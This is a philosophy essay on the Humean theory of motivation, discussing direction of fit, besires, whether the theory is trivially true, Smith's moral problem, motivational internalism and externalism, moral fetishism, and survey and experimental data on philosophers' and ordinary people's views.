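Frost thinks all these repairs are attempts to save a hopeless idea. If there really are two opposite directions of fit, one relation, such as "ought to fit", should run from mind to world in one case and from world to mind in the other. That would explain why there are exactly two directions, since a pair can be ordered in only two ways. But philosophers keep having to hedge when they describe the relation. John Searle, who popularised the term "direction of fit", wrote that when a desire goes unfulfilled it is "so to speak" the fault of the world, and Platts said only that the world should "crudely" change to fit our desires.

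A belief ought to fit the facts, whatever it is about, but if a man wants to commit a murder out of curiosity, there is no moral sense in which the world ought to fit his desire. Frost argues that any precise norm will need exceptions for desires that it doesn't need for beliefs, so the two directions of fit won't mirror each other.

Smith's definition avoids norms, but it is lopsided too. It gives belief one tendency, to disappear in the face of contrary perceptions, and desire two, to endure despite them and to make its holder act. Disappearing is the opposite of enduring, but the definition gives belief no tendency opposite to making someone act. As Frost points out, it therefore leaves room for a state that disappears in the face of contrary perceptions and also makes people act. One could define any number of other "directions" by combining dispositions differently.

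Frost reads Anscombe's story of the shopper and the detective as comparing beliefs with actions such as the shopper's, which can be mistaken in a different way, rather than comparing two kinds of mental state. On this reading, Anscombe did not claim that the world ought to fit anybody's desires.

Smith does not need beliefs and desires to be symmetrical, because two kinds of state can differ without being mirror images. But without symmetry, he loses the assurance that there are only two kinds of state to consider, which he needs for his premise that desires are the only states the world must fit.

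Some critics have argued that no single conception of direction of fit supports every step of Smith's argument. He says that a person whose goal does not match the world has *grounds* for changing the world, which suits a normative conception. He also says that her goal explains why she acted, which suits a dispositional conception better, since people often fail to do what they have grounds for doing. To exclude beliefs, he needs a conception on which nothing can have both directions of fit. Archer's comes closest, but it doesn't mention goals. If "direction of fit" changes its meaning from one step to the next, Smith's conclusion does not follow.

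### Whether a besire is incoherent

Smith argues against besires by supposing that a single state is both a belief that p and a desire that p, and that its holder has a perception with the content that not p. As a belief, the state would tend to disappear, but as a desire, it would tend to endure. Smith concludes that the idea of such a state is "just plain incoherent".

Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, agrees that this state would be incoherent but denies that anyone has to believe in it. A belief that p could respond to evidence about p while disposing its holder to bring about something else, q. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false. Yet the belief disposes her to be faithful and to condemn adulterers, not to make adultery wrong. Law credits a similar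 reply to M. O. Little, and Gregory relies on it too.

In the niece's case, p is that she ought to visit her aunt, and q is that she visits. When she notices that she is still on the sofa, she learns that q is not yet true, so the state remains and she looks up the buses. If her aunt rings to say that she has a houseful of guests and wants an early night, the niece gets evidence against p, and the state disappears. Smith's argument does not rule out a state that behaves like this.

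A Humean could rule out besires as incoherent by replacing Smith's account with Archer's, but this wouldn't show that beliefs can't motivate by themselves. On Archer's account, belief-like states can be true and desire-like states can't, so no state can be both. The belief that adultery is wrong is belief-like because it can be a premise, which leaves open whether it can motivate anyone to stay faithful. The anti-Humean thinks that a state that can be true can also move people by itself, and she can keep that view even if Archer's definitions prevent her from calling the state desire-like.

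She can also repeat the reply about different contents. A sergeant who tells a recruit "You're on guard duty at six" makes a statement that the rota could confirm, and also orders him to turn up. If one remark can do both, perhaps one state of mind can too. A Humean may insist that the sergeant has performed two acts, and that a supposed besire is likewise two attitudes. He would then need a way to count attitudes, which Archer's account does not provide.

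Law argues that a state could have both directions of fit, even towards a single content, if the directions are norms of different kinds. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum to believe that pixies are marching along a wall, and you come to believe it. You ought to give up the belief because the evidence is against it, and you ought to keep it because it will make you rich. The example shows that two kinds of norm can conflict over a single state, but not that one state can be both a belief and a desire, since you may not care whether there are pixies on the wall.

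Fileva (2021, *A State of Besire*) proposes hope as a real example of a besire. A novelist who has sold 20 copies of a self-published book hopes to win the Nobel Prize. His hope is groundless, as a belief can be, though merely *wanting* the prize would not be. Like a desire, it can survive strong evidence that he won't win, but it will tend to vanish once the judges announce the result. Fileva denies that hope is just a belief and a desire together. Alex and Vera each have a lottery ticket, want to win, and think winning is possible but unlikely. But Alex hopes to win and keeps thinking about what he would buy, while Vera won't let herself hope.

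Sinhababu could say that Alex's desire holds his attention more strongly. But even if hope is a single state with both directions of fit, it is not a belief that what one hopes for will happen. The novelist can hope for the prize without believing that he will get it, so hope is not evidence that a belief alone could motivate someone.

Smith's fallback argument is that besires are implausible even if they are coherent, because depression seems to take away people's motivation but leave their moral beliefs intact. Bromwich replies that Smith merely assumes that depressed people still sincerely make the judgements they used to act on. She cites clinical studies which found that depression impairs thinking as well as motivation and makes people unduly negative about themselves, their surroundings and their future. This is weak support for her view, because a depressed niece who thinks too badly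 of herself might be all the more convinced that she ought to visit her aunt and is failing her.

Gregory's comparison of desire with beer provides a better defence. Beer has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. Similarly, the depressed niece could still have the besire, and her depression could be preventing its usual effect. Smith cannot easily object, since he also thinks people can have dispositions that something else prevents them from showing.

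Bromwich goes much further and claims that all beliefs can motivate. In her example, Margot supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. But she shakes her head when a colleague asks whether she knew this, expects nothing in particular when she reads an article about them, and draws no conclusions about other turtles. It is hard to accept that she has the belief. Bromwich takes this to show that believing something includes being disposed to act as if it were true. But she has to add that Margot has no desire to be dishonest, because if Margot wanted to mislead her colleague, she could shake her head and still believe that the turtles are endangered. So how Margot's belief disposes her to act depends on what she wants, as a Humean would expect.

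### What remains if only goals are kept

Smith could drop the direction-of-fit metaphor and keep only his starting point, that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal. The niece tries another route whenever one fails, so she is in some state that persists through these setbacks and leads her to do whatever she thinks will get her to her aunt. We can recognise that state without knowing how beliefs in general respond to perceptions. If "desire" just means that state, then claim (1), that action needs a desire, still holds.

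Without direction of fit, claim (2), that belief alone never suffices to motivate action, and claim (3), that beliefs and desires are separable, need other support. Smith used direction of fit to show that the persisting state could not be the niece's belief that she ought to go. Without it, he needs evidence that the belief and the goal can exist separately.

A belief about means doesn't give anyone a goal by itself. The belief that the number 12 stops outside the aunt's house would lead a niece who wants to visit her to take the bus, and a nephew who wants to avoid her to stay off it. But the belief that one ought to visit her already favours one outcome over the others. To show that this belief also needs a separate desire to motivate action, a Humean will point to people who seem to have such a belief and are not moved at all, such as the exhausted paramedic. McDowell would say that her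 view of the situation has changed, and nothing in the idea of having a goal shows that he is wrong.

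## Whether the theory is substantive or true by definition

If "desire" just means the state that keeps someone trying until she reaches her goal, it is hard to deny that action needs a desire. But perhaps this is now too easy to prove:

1. A desire is any state that moves someone to act.
2. Whoever acts for a reason is in some state that moves her.
3. Therefore, whoever acts for a reason has a desire.

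A rationalist can accept all of this. She thinks the niece's belief that she ought to visit her aunt motivated the visit. By this definition the belief is a desire, so the conclusion is true and the rationalist does not have to change her view.

Mark Platts raised the worry in 1979, in a passage that Proctor discusses. Humeans insist that people who do something because they think it desirable also desire it. Platts said that if this means they feel a desire, it is "phenomenologically false", and if it doesn't, it is "utterly vacuous". Smith replies that people have desires they don't feel. This answers the charge of falsehood but not that of vacuity.

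### Two senses of "desire"

The philosopher G. F. Schueler imagines going to a committee meeting that he has "absolutely no desire whatsoever" to attend. He calls the kind of desire he lacks a proper desire, and people often act without one. But if he goes of his own free will, even if only out of duty, there is also a sense in which he must have wanted to go. Following Davidson, Schueler calls wanting in this second sense a pro attitude.

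Humeans can safely claim that every action needs a pro attitude, but this does little to support their theory. Davidson's list of pro attitudes includes moral views, so, as Proctor points out, a moral judgement could be both a belief and a pro attitude, and could motivate Schueler to go to his meeting without any further desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers also dispute whether pro attitudes are one kind of mental state or many. If they are many, the claim that every action needs one is uninformative, because it doesn't specify which kind of state is needed.

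Michael Huemer, in a blog essay that draws on his book *Ethical Intuitionism*, lists four kinds of motive: appetites such as hunger, emotions such as fear, concern for one's own long-term interest, and concern to do what is right overall. He says that if "desire" covers all four, it is trivial that all intentional action comes from desire. He thinks the word ordinarily covers only appetites and emotions, and that the theory is then obviously false, because people sometimes turn down what they want when they judge it unwise or unjust.

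Huemer is probably wrong about the ordinary use of "desire". People say they want to retire comfortably or to do the right thing, and most students in Pigden's survey accepted an explanation that mentioned a police officer's desire to do his duty. "Desire" can therefore include prudence and conscience without meaning "whatever moves people". That meaning leaves open whether everyone who acts has a desire.

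A Humean can also challenge what people like Schueler say about themselves. Gregory points out in *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead* that "I don't want to go" can mean either that the speaker has no desire to go or that she has a desire not to go. Someone who says "I really don't want to visit the dentist" is reporting a strong desire not to go, since the mere absence of a desire can't be strong. She may also want to go, for the sake of her teeth. People sometimes even deny having obvious desires, rather than just leaving them out as Davidson's sailor did. A man might say that he doesn't want to go to work when he means only that he doesn't enjoy it, though he wants the pay.

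This explains many of the supposed counterexamples without giving "desire" a special meaning. Schueler's case is harder, because "absolutely no desire whatsoever" doesn't sound like it means that he wants to stay away. Perhaps he means that he has no desire worth mentioning. But Gregory's point shows only that such remarks are consistent with a desire to go, so Humeans still need evidence that Schueler has one.

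Humeans might reply that desiring something just is being inclined to bring it about, so no further evidence is needed. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call this the main dogma about desire, and say philosophers often assume it but rarely defend it in detail. If Romeo says he desires to see Juliet, he seems to express more than an inclination to take steps towards seeing her. A rival view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, is that to desire something is to see it as good. If this view deserves consideration, the claim that desires are essentially motivating states is not trivial, and Humeans have to argue for it.

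### Egg-breakers and Higgs bosons

Qu, in *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, argues that Hume's claim that passions set our ends cannot be a truth about concepts. Qu is responding to Barry Stroud and John Bricke, who use modern accounts of desire to interpret Hume. Stroud suggests that desiring something may simply mean being in a state in which one does what one believes will lead to it. Bricke uses Smith's account of direction of fit to argue that if a value judgement plays the major part in explaining an action, it must be a desire and not a belief.

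Qu presents a dilemma. If "desire" means only "whatever sets our ends", then the claim that desires set our ends is like the claim that egg-breakers break eggs, which names the cause of broken eggs without explaining what it is. Hume mocked ancient philosophers for this sort of explanation, saying they attributed anything puzzling to "a faculty or an occult quality". He also meant to refute the rationalists, but they could accept this definition and add that reason is a passion.

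If "desire" means something more, such as a state with a particular feeling, the claim is no longer empty. But Hume held that, for all we can tell before experience, anything may cause anything, so nobody can establish the claim just by thinking about concepts. Similarly, if we define egg-breakers as hard, heavy objects, we have to examine broken eggs to find out whether egg-breakers broke them.

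Qu accepts defining things partly by what they do. Physicists describe the Higgs boson as the particle that gives other particles mass, but also as a vibration of a certain field. If tiny fairies turned out to be giving particles their mass, physicists would not conclude that Higgs bosons were fairies. Humeans can likewise define desire partly as the state that sets someone's ends, as long as they then check whether the state that does this fits the rest of their description of desire.

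This is a good objection to Stroud and Bricke, but a Humean could avoid the conflict with Hume's view of causation. We know from the meaning of the word that nothing counts as sunburn unless the sun caused it, but that doesn't limit what can redden skin. Similarly, a Humean could say that nothing counts as an *action* unless a desire caused it, while allowing that anything might have caused the niece's legs to carry her to the bus stop.

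But a rationalist needn't care whether behavior caused by belief alone counts as an action. A burn from a sunlamp hurts just as much as a sunburn. If a belief alone led the niece to visit her aunt, she still went knowingly and for what she thought was a good reason, and her visit is just as interesting whether or not we call it an action.

Qu sets Smith's own theory aside because it concerns what it is to have a goal, not what causes action. Smith's theory is substantive because of its premise that having a goal can never consist in having a belief. Bromwich and other defenders of besires deny this premise. Without it, Smith's claim that everyone who acts has a desire would be as uncontroversial as the claim about pro attitudes.

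*What Kind of Theory is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (Arruda 2016) comes close to the opposite conclusion from Qu's. Arruda thinks defenders have left it unclear whether the theory belongs to psychology or metaphysics, and that the changes needed to make the psychological version tenable leave it "virtually philosophically empty". She finds only the metaphysical version plausible, but that version has to explain why only desires can motivate. In *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019), she complains that Humeans often assume the explanation is some essential feature of desires, such as their direction of fit.

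Whether the psychological version is empty depends on what it predicts, which is best examined in a case where the person seems to have no desire.

### The student who stays in to revise

Qu's example is a student who reluctantly revises for a test instead of going to a party. She feels drawn to the party but has no felt wish to revise, and it seems to her that she is following reason by staying in. Hume would say that a calm passion keeps her at her desk and that she mistakes it for reason. The obvious objection is that this explanation is ad hoc, because Hume's only ground for believing in the passion seems to be that his theory requires it. Stroud and Cohon both find his evidence inadequate.

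Several commentators, including Smith, have taken Hume to mean that people don't feel calm passions at all. Qu disagrees, noting that Hume says they produce "little emotion", not none, and that people confuse them with reason because the two feel similar. A careful enough observer could tell them apart, which Qu illustrates with a story Hume borrowed from *Don Quixote*, in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen could taste iron and leather in a hogshead of wine when nobody else could.

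In Hume's version of the story, the drinkers emptied the hogshead and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom, which showed that the kinsmen had better palates and not just livelier imaginations. If one student reports a faint desire to revise and another reports only a belief that she should, we have no similar way to check their reports.

Qu accepts that many students would report only a belief, so the rest of the defence concerns how to choose between theories. Like Sinhababu, Qu argues that the Humean theory is simpler than the rationalist's. It also doesn't need a faculty of practical reason, which Qu thinks rationalists leave mysterious, and it follows Hume's rule that the same effect always has the same cause. For example, a match and a bolt of lightning can both start a fire, but the deeper cause each time is heat acting on something combustible. Qu argues that once a theory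 is strong enough, we may reinterpret a few awkward cases to fit it, and so conclude that the student has a calm passion she hasn't recognised.

Positing something unobserved to explain what we observe is a respectable way to do science. Astronomers posited Neptune to explain irregularities in the orbits of other planets, as Qu mentions, and later found it. But they also posited a planet called Vulcan to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, which turned out to require a new theory of gravity instead. The student's calm passion likewise may or may not exist, and we can't tell which until someone looks for it.

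Hume did not always prefer the simpler theory. Some philosophers held that everyone acts only from self-love, which is simpler than Hume's own view, and he blamed their mistake on a "love of simplicity". They explained away kindness by positing a hidden selfish motive, much as Hume explains away the student's sense of duty by positing a hidden passion. Qu replies that the theory of self-love faces clearer counterexamples. If so, the strength of the counterexamples matters more than simplicity, and we still have to ask what motivates the student.

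The rule about causes doesn't help much either. Qu expects rationalists to be unwilling to name a deeper cause that reason and passion share, but Scanlon names one, seeing something as a reason. Qu has a good answer to the belief-only theories that Leffler considers simpler, since Hume describes many cases in which reasoning moves only people who already care about the result.

Both sides agree that some state sets the student's ends, and Qu infers too quickly from this that only how the state feels could show whether it is a belief or a desire. The two sides can still disagree about what else the state will do. If the student has a calm aversion to failing, she should be uneasy when she can't find her notes and relieved when her teacher cancels the test. Sinhababu uses independent signs of this kind to identify desires. Most students would show them, so it is reasonable to guess that most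 students have a calm passion. The hard case for Hume would be a student who works all evening, hears that the test is off, and feels nothing either way.

### Desires that nobody notices

A related charge against Smith's argument is that no evidence could count against it. Critics point to people like Schueler, who act without noticing any desire to do so. They also point to patients with clinical depression, described by the philosopher Swartzer, who say they want to do things but have no motivation to do them. Since Smith thinks a desire disposes people to act, these patients seem to be counterexamples to his account of desire.

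A defender of Smith can say that Schueler has a desire he isn't aware of, and that the patients' desires do motivate them, but too weakly for them to notice. Each answer is plausible, but together they imply that people can be wrong both about whether they have a desire and about how strongly it moves them. Nothing people say about their own motives could then refute Smith, so his critics can fairly call his argument unfalsifiable.

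The problem is that a Humean can pick whichever unnoticed desire fits what someone has already done. Allowing for unnoticed desires is not itself a problem, since the man who walked home past his former girlfriend's flat probably had one.

Suppose a woman leaves a party because the host has insulted her. Proctor thinks she may just be reacting to the insult, and that a Humean will have to invent a desire for her, such as a desire to avoid further insults or to show her displeasure. If she wants to avoid further insults, she should be happy to stay once the host has gone to bed. If she wants to show her displeasure, she should want him to see her go. A Humean who attributes one of these desires to her could therefore turn out to be wrong. If neither fits her behavior and the Humean still insists she must have had *some* desire, Proctor's complaint is justified.

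Being impossible to refute by observation isn't always a fault in a claim, since arithmetic can't be refuted that way either. Smith originally claimed only to say what having a goal consists in, and critics can test that claim by looking for flaws in his reasoning. But he has since added that desires and beliefs *cause* actions, and that claim needs evidence. The charge of unfalsifiability also doesn't apply to every Humean, since Sinhababu gives independent signs of desire, so observation could refute his theory.

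### Four readings of the theory

Like May, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace thinks rationalists can accept that action requires a desire in a broad sense, according to a review of his essays (*Normativity and the Will*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He thinks the argument that action is goal-directed goes wrong only when Humeans add that reasoning has a purely cognitive role and so cannot by itself explain a desire.

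The answer to the charge of triviality therefore depends on which claim a Humean is making.

| Reading | What would refute it | Who would deny it | Does it threaten the rationalist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action needs a desire, where "desire" means whatever moves someone | Nothing | Hardly anyone, though Huemer calls it trivial | No |
| Acting for a reason requires a goal, and no belief can be the having of a goal | A coherent case of a belief that also plays the part of a goal | Bromwich and other defenders of besires | Only a rationalist who thinks that some beliefs are also motivating states |
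| A desire with independent signs, such as effects on pleasure and attention, helps to cause every human action | Someone who acts for a reason and shows none of the signs | Platts, Schueler and Huemer | Only a rationalist who thinks that beliefs can move people without first producing such a desire |
| Reasoning cannot produce a new intrinsic desire unless it starts from a desire | Someone who has no relevant desire, reasons from beliefs alone, and comes to want something for its own sake | Nagel, Darwall, May and Smith | Yes |

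Even the last of these claims can become true by definition if "desire" is defined too broadly. May warns against counting a mere disposition to pass from one state of mind to another as a desire. If a Humean did so, the niece would have had a desire before she started reasoning simply because she could reason her way to one.

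## Moral judgement and the three claims that seem to conflict

Hume wanted to show that reason is inert because he needed this for an argument about morality. In Book 3 of the *Treatise*, Hume argues:

1. Morals excite passions, and produce or prevent actions.
2. Reason alone cannot do this.
3. Therefore, the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason.

Hume's evidence for the first premise is that people take great trouble to teach morality, which would be pointless if it had no influence, and that a sense of duty or injustice often governs what they do. Pigden, in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, answers that it would also be pointless to print health warnings on cigarette packets if they had no influence. The belief that smoking kills does influence smokers, but only because they want to live. Moral beliefs might work the same way, through a desire to do right that parents instil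 along with the beliefs. Hume needs morals to move people without a separate desire, and his evidence doesn't show that they do.

Many philosophers have read the argument as a proof that moral judgements are not beliefs. Pigden thinks the argument begs the question on this reading. The second premise rests on Hume's argument from two kinds of reasoning, which covers only beliefs that compare ideas and beliefs about causes and effects, and so leaves out moral beliefs from the start.

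Hume probably didn't intend this conclusion. He compared virtue and vice to sounds, colours, heat and cold. "This rose is red" can be true even if being red is just a matter of how roses look to people, and Pigden argues that Hume thought the same about "this action is right".

### A version that is strictly inconsistent

In *The Moral Problem*, Smith restated the difficulty as three claims that are each attractive but seem to conflict:

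1. Moral judgements are beliefs. (This is cognitivism.)
2. Other things being equal, someone who judges it right to do something has a motivation to do it. (This is a form of motivational internalism.)
3. Motivation requires a desire as well as a belief, and the two are separate states.

Smith says these claims only appear inconsistent. Star, in *Smith, Michael*, explains that the claims seem to conflict when we forget the words "other things being equal". An exhausted niece can believe that she ought to visit her aunt but have no desire to go. If the belief and the desire are separate states that usually occur together, all three claims are true.

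Deleting "other things being equal" doesn't quite produce a contradiction either. Perhaps everyone who can make moral judgements has a desire to do what is right, although Faraci and McPherson (2017) point out in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* that it is hard to see why everyone *must* have one. The philosopher Jon Tresan found another way to avoid the contradiction. If a "Tuesday belief" is any belief that someone has on a Tuesday, then necessarily people have Tuesday beliefs only on Tuesdays, but they could have the same beliefs on a Wednesday, when those beliefs wouldn't count as Tuesday beliefs. Similarly, perhaps a belief counts as a moral judgement only while its holder has some motivation to act on it.

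The following version closes both loopholes:

1. To judge that one ought to do something is to have a certain belief.
2. Nobody could be in the state of mind that this judgement consists in without having some motivation to do the thing.
3. Motivation requires a desire, and someone could have any given belief without having any desire that would move her to act on it.

Claims (1) and (3) together imply that the niece could make her judgement and have no motivation to visit, which (2) rules out. Claim (3) is slightly stronger than separability, because it requires that she could lack every relevant desire at once.

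Philosophers who want to prove that moral judgements are not beliefs may not need such a strong second claim. Eggers argues in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism* that it is enough if every moral judgement *can* motivate by itself. But then the argument needs a stronger Humean premise, that beliefs by themselves can neither motivate people nor produce new motives. Otherwise a belief could produce a desire that produces an action, which would make the belief the action's grandmother, in Pigden's image. Smith rejects this stronger premise. So the argument needs a controversial claim about either moral judgement or belief.

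### Denying that moral judgements are beliefs

Non-cognitivists reject the first claim. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer held that if I tell someone that he acted wrongly in stealing money, I state only that he stole it. The word "wrongly" expresses my disapproval, as a tone of horror would. Simon Blackburn has defended a more sophisticated view of this kind. The best argument for non-cognitivism is that it easily explains why moral judgements motivate. If the niece's judgement that she ought to visit is already a desire-like attitude towards visiting, it can motivate her without a further desire.

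The main problem with denying that moral judgements are beliefs is that people reason with them as they do with beliefs. A standard example, adapted from one of Peter Geach's, is "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong". Someone can accept this sentence without disapproving of lying, so "lying is wrong" does not express disapproval here. Yet it must mean the same here as it does on its own, or nobody could combine this sentence with "Lying is wrong" to conclude that getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

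Blackburn suggested that the "if" sentence expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying but not of getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion then has a combination of attitudes that he disapproves of. This fault looks more like hypocrisy than self-contradiction.

Non-cognitivists also have to explain people who make moral judgements and remain unmoved. Faraci and McPherson note that some desire-like states, such as general plans, usually motivate but don't have to. If moral judgements are like plans, non-cognitivism can still be true. But then the strict second claim is false, so non-cognitivists can no longer use it to argue for their view.

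### Denying that beliefs need a separate desire

McDowell, Dancy and Shafer-Landau reject the Humean claim and hold that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves. The best argument for this view, from Nagel and McDowell, is that citing a desire may add nothing to the explanation of a moral action. Shafer-Landau adds a non-moral case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer and enrols in law school. Her courses don't interest her, and she drops out after spending a summer working as a carpenter, which she loves. Shafer-Landau thinks she never wanted to be a lawyer and enrolled because she falsely believed that she did.

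The encyclopedia's reply is that she may have wanted to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like, or that she may have wanted to please her parents. These ordinary explanations make the case weak evidence against Humeans.

Pigden has better examples, though he uses them only against the stronger premise that beliefs never produce new desires without an earlier desire. When Thomas Hobbes was forty, he found a copy of Euclid open at Pythagoras' theorem. He swore it was impossible, followed the proof back through the earlier ones until it convinced him, and fell in love with geometry. He later wanted to square the circle. Pigden thinks Hobbes had only a disposition to acquire such desires, much as someone with a taste for chocolate tends to want it when she sees it. A Humean can answer that Hobbes was already curious whether the theorem was true. That curiosity explains why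 he kept reading, but it is less clear that it explains his new passion for geometry.

Pigden also borrows an argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. Most adults want their lives to go well in the long run, but nobody is born with this desire, because a baby has no idea of itself as someone who lasts through time. People acquire the desire once they have that idea, and they don't want their lives to go well merely as a means to something else. This challenges any Humean who answers Nagel by citing people's standing concern for their own future. But having the idea may be necessary for the concern without producing it, and a child may develop the concern without reasoning her way to it.

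The main difficulty with rejecting the Humean claim is explaining why moral beliefs sometimes fail to motivate. McDowell has to say that people who are unmoved don't see their situation as a virtuous person would. Shafer-Landau more plausibly allows that exhaustion, depression or a strong contrary impulse can stop a moral belief from motivating. But this also means rejecting the strict second claim. Since that alone removes the contradiction, he needs a separate argument against the Humean theory.

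### Making the link depend on rationality

Smith accepts cognitivism and the Humean theory but weakens the second claim. On his view, someone who judges it right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. He supports this with an account of what moral judgements are about. Roughly, the niece's judgement that it would be right to visit is the belief that she would want herself to visit if she were fully rational. If she believes this and has no desire to go, her state of mind is incoherent. She can still have the belief without the desire, as Humeans require.

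This solution is attractive because it explains both why moral judgements usually motivate and why they can fail to. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that it may be trivial, because if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, nobody could deny that rational people want to do it. Smith can reply that by rationality he means coherence, which we can understand without mentioning moral motivation. For example, it is incoherent to believe both that it is Monday and that it isn't.

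A more serious problem is that Smith's solution depends on his account of moral judgement. He has since given up his argument that all fully rational people would want the same things. Without it, the niece's belief about what she would want if she were rational may be about her own ideals and not about what is right. Smith also has to say that anyone who makes a moral judgement and doesn't care is irrational, which many philosophers find hard to believe.

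### The amoralist

Externalists such as David Brink and Sigrún Svavarsdóttir deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate even rational people. Their best argument appeals to the amoralist, someone who judges that an action is right and does not care. Michael Stocker described a politician who in his youth worked to relieve suffering all over the world but now concerns himself only with his family and close friends. He knows that he could still do a lot to help others, but he no longer wants to. He doesn't seem depressed or confused.

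R. M. Hare thought that some apparent amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. A criminal who tells a judge that he knows what he did was wrong may mean only that other people call it wrong. This explanation doesn't fit Stocker's politician very well, since he used to mean what he said about helping people and has given no sign that he means anything different now.

A better reply, which Stocker himself considered, is that the politician may think he has already done his share. If so, he no longer judges that he ought to help, and his lack of motivation is no problem for internalists. Externalists therefore need an example of someone who thinks she still has the duty but isn't motivated to act on it. In Faraci and McPherson's example, vegan philosophers often meet people who seem sincere when they say they are convinced that they ought to be vegan but have no motivation to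 do it.

Internalists can say that these people are motivated, but too weakly to notice. But like the unnoticed desires that Humeans attribute to people, such a motivation should have some detectable effect, such as a slight preference for the vegan dish when two dishes are equally good. Some philosophers think that certain patients with brain damage are real amoralists, but whether they are depends on the clinical evidence.

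Other internalists look for the necessary connection outside the individual judgement. Some say that an unmotivated judgement must be suitably related to judgements that do motivate, such as the politician's own earlier ones. Others look for these motivating judgements in the person's community. Faraci and McPherson imagine a planet whose inhabitants say that they "ought" to save the dying and care for their children, but are not at all moved by these judgements. Their word "ought" seems not to mean what ours does. But even if this communal view is right, an individual can make a moral judgement without any motivation, so the view does not conflict with cognitivism and the Humean theory.

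The main difficulty for externalism is explaining why motivation follows moral judgement as reliably as it does. Brink appeals to human nature. If sympathy is as deep and widespread as Hume thought, most people will have some desire to do what they think morality requires, though they could have lacked it. Svavarsdóttir appeals to a desire to be moral, which leads people to want to do what they judge to be right.

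### The charge of moral fetishism

Smith argues that explanations like Svavarsdóttir's misdescribe good people. Suppose you have always voted for the libertarians, and a friend convinces you that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If you are good and strong-willed, you will come to want to vote for them. An externalist can't explain this new desire by your old desire to vote for the libertarians, so it seems the externalist must say that you already had a standing desire to do whatever is right.

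Philosophers call the desire to do what is right, as such, a desire *de dicto*, because the idea of rightness is part of what you want. Someone who wants *de re* to do what is right wants particular things she considers right, such as to be honest or to help a friend, for their own sake. Smith thinks good people have desires of this second kind. In his view, a man who wants to save his wife from danger only because he wants to do what is right cares about the wrong thing. Smith calls caring only about doing what one believes to be right "a fetish or moral vice".

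If Smith is right, his argument is also a problem for Humeans who think that reasoning cannot produce new intrinsic desires, since they too may have to explain the niece's visit by a standing desire to do what she ought to do.

Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, replies that the man with the endangered wife has not changed his mind, so his case doesn't show how good people respond when they do. Lillehammer also gives cases in which wanting to do what is right, whatever it is, seems admirable. In one, a woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. For the moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, but she judges that an affair would be wrong, and her desire to do what is right stops her. In another, a father learns that his son is a murderer and will be executed if the father informs the police. The father informs them because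 he thinks it is right. It would be strange to think less of him because he had no independent desire to send his son to his death.

Externalists can also say that good people both want to do what is right and care about particular people for their own sake. Pigden joined Amnesty International because he wanted a good cause, and then came to care about political prisoners for their own sake. He imagines writing gladly one night on behalf of an imprisoned philosopher whose politics he likes, and the next night writing for a member of a sect whose views he detests, only because he thinks he should.

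Externalists often don't need the general desire. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, describes a woman who thinks it right not to give money to beggars, partly because she expects them to spend it on drugs. When she learns that they won't, her existing desire to help people in need is enough to make her want to give. Even if she changes her mind about what makes actions right, she may already want to do the kind of thing she now approves of. Strandberg admits that this will not explain every case. For the other cases, Lillehammer suggests that a moral belief may directly cause a new desire, and that people whose moral beliefs don't do this are not always irrational. Humeans who think beliefs alone cannot produce desires cannot use this suggestion.

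Lillehammer finally argues that the charge of moral fetishism applies to Smith's own view. Suppose a man comes to believe that doctors should refuse a woman an abortion even when she and the child will otherwise both die. On Smith's principle, he is irrational if he has no motivation to act on this belief. But someone whose motives followed his moral judgements, however terrible, would be a kind of moral fetishist too. Smith can reply that it is sometimes better to be incoherent than to act on a terrible belief. That seems right, but his original argument still fails, because a desire to do what is right is a useful safeguard in someone who also cares about other people.

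### Surveys and experiments on internalism

Philosophers are almost evenly divided between internalism and externalism about moral motivation. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey was sent to 7,685 philosophers who publish in English or work in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. Of the 1,429 who answered the question on moral motivation, 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39 per cent externalism. Another 12 per cent were undecided, and 6 per cent found the question too unclear to answer. In comparable departments, support for internalism fell from 35 to 30 per cent between 2009 and 2020, while support for externalism rose from 30 to 33 per cent.

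The survey question did not distinguish strict internalism from weaker versions such as Smith's. But in the same survey, 69 per cent favoured cognitivism and only 21 per cent non-cognitivism. At least 247 of the 586 internalists therefore didn't favour non-cognitivism, so many philosophers who think moral judgement is tied to motivation do not conclude that moral judgements aren't beliefs.

*In the Thick of Moral Motivation* reports four online experiments with ordinary people in the United States. Each participant read a short story about someone who had lost the motivation to do something or, in one case, had never had it. Some participants then said whether this person *believes* that he or she ought to do it, and others said whether, "at least on some level", the person *thinks* so.

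| Person in the story | Participants analysed | Said the person "believes" it | Said the person "thinks" it on some level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician who no longer has any motivation to help the poor | 157 | 60% | 78% |
| Similar politician who could help at almost no cost | 101 | 46% | 69% |
| Politician who never supported helping the poor | 67 | 0% | 6% |
| Sandwich-shop employee who now lies about his overtime | 58 | 17% | 76% |
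| Similar employee who knows of no valid moral reason against honesty | 77 | 16% | 55% |
| Copy editor who no longer corrects comma splices | 62 | 65% | 87% |

The researchers conclude that people have two concepts of belief. A "thin" belief just stores information, while a "thick" belief also involves emotion, motivation or something similar. If they are right, internalism is true of thick moral beliefs and externalism is true of thin ones, so the dispute is merely verbal.

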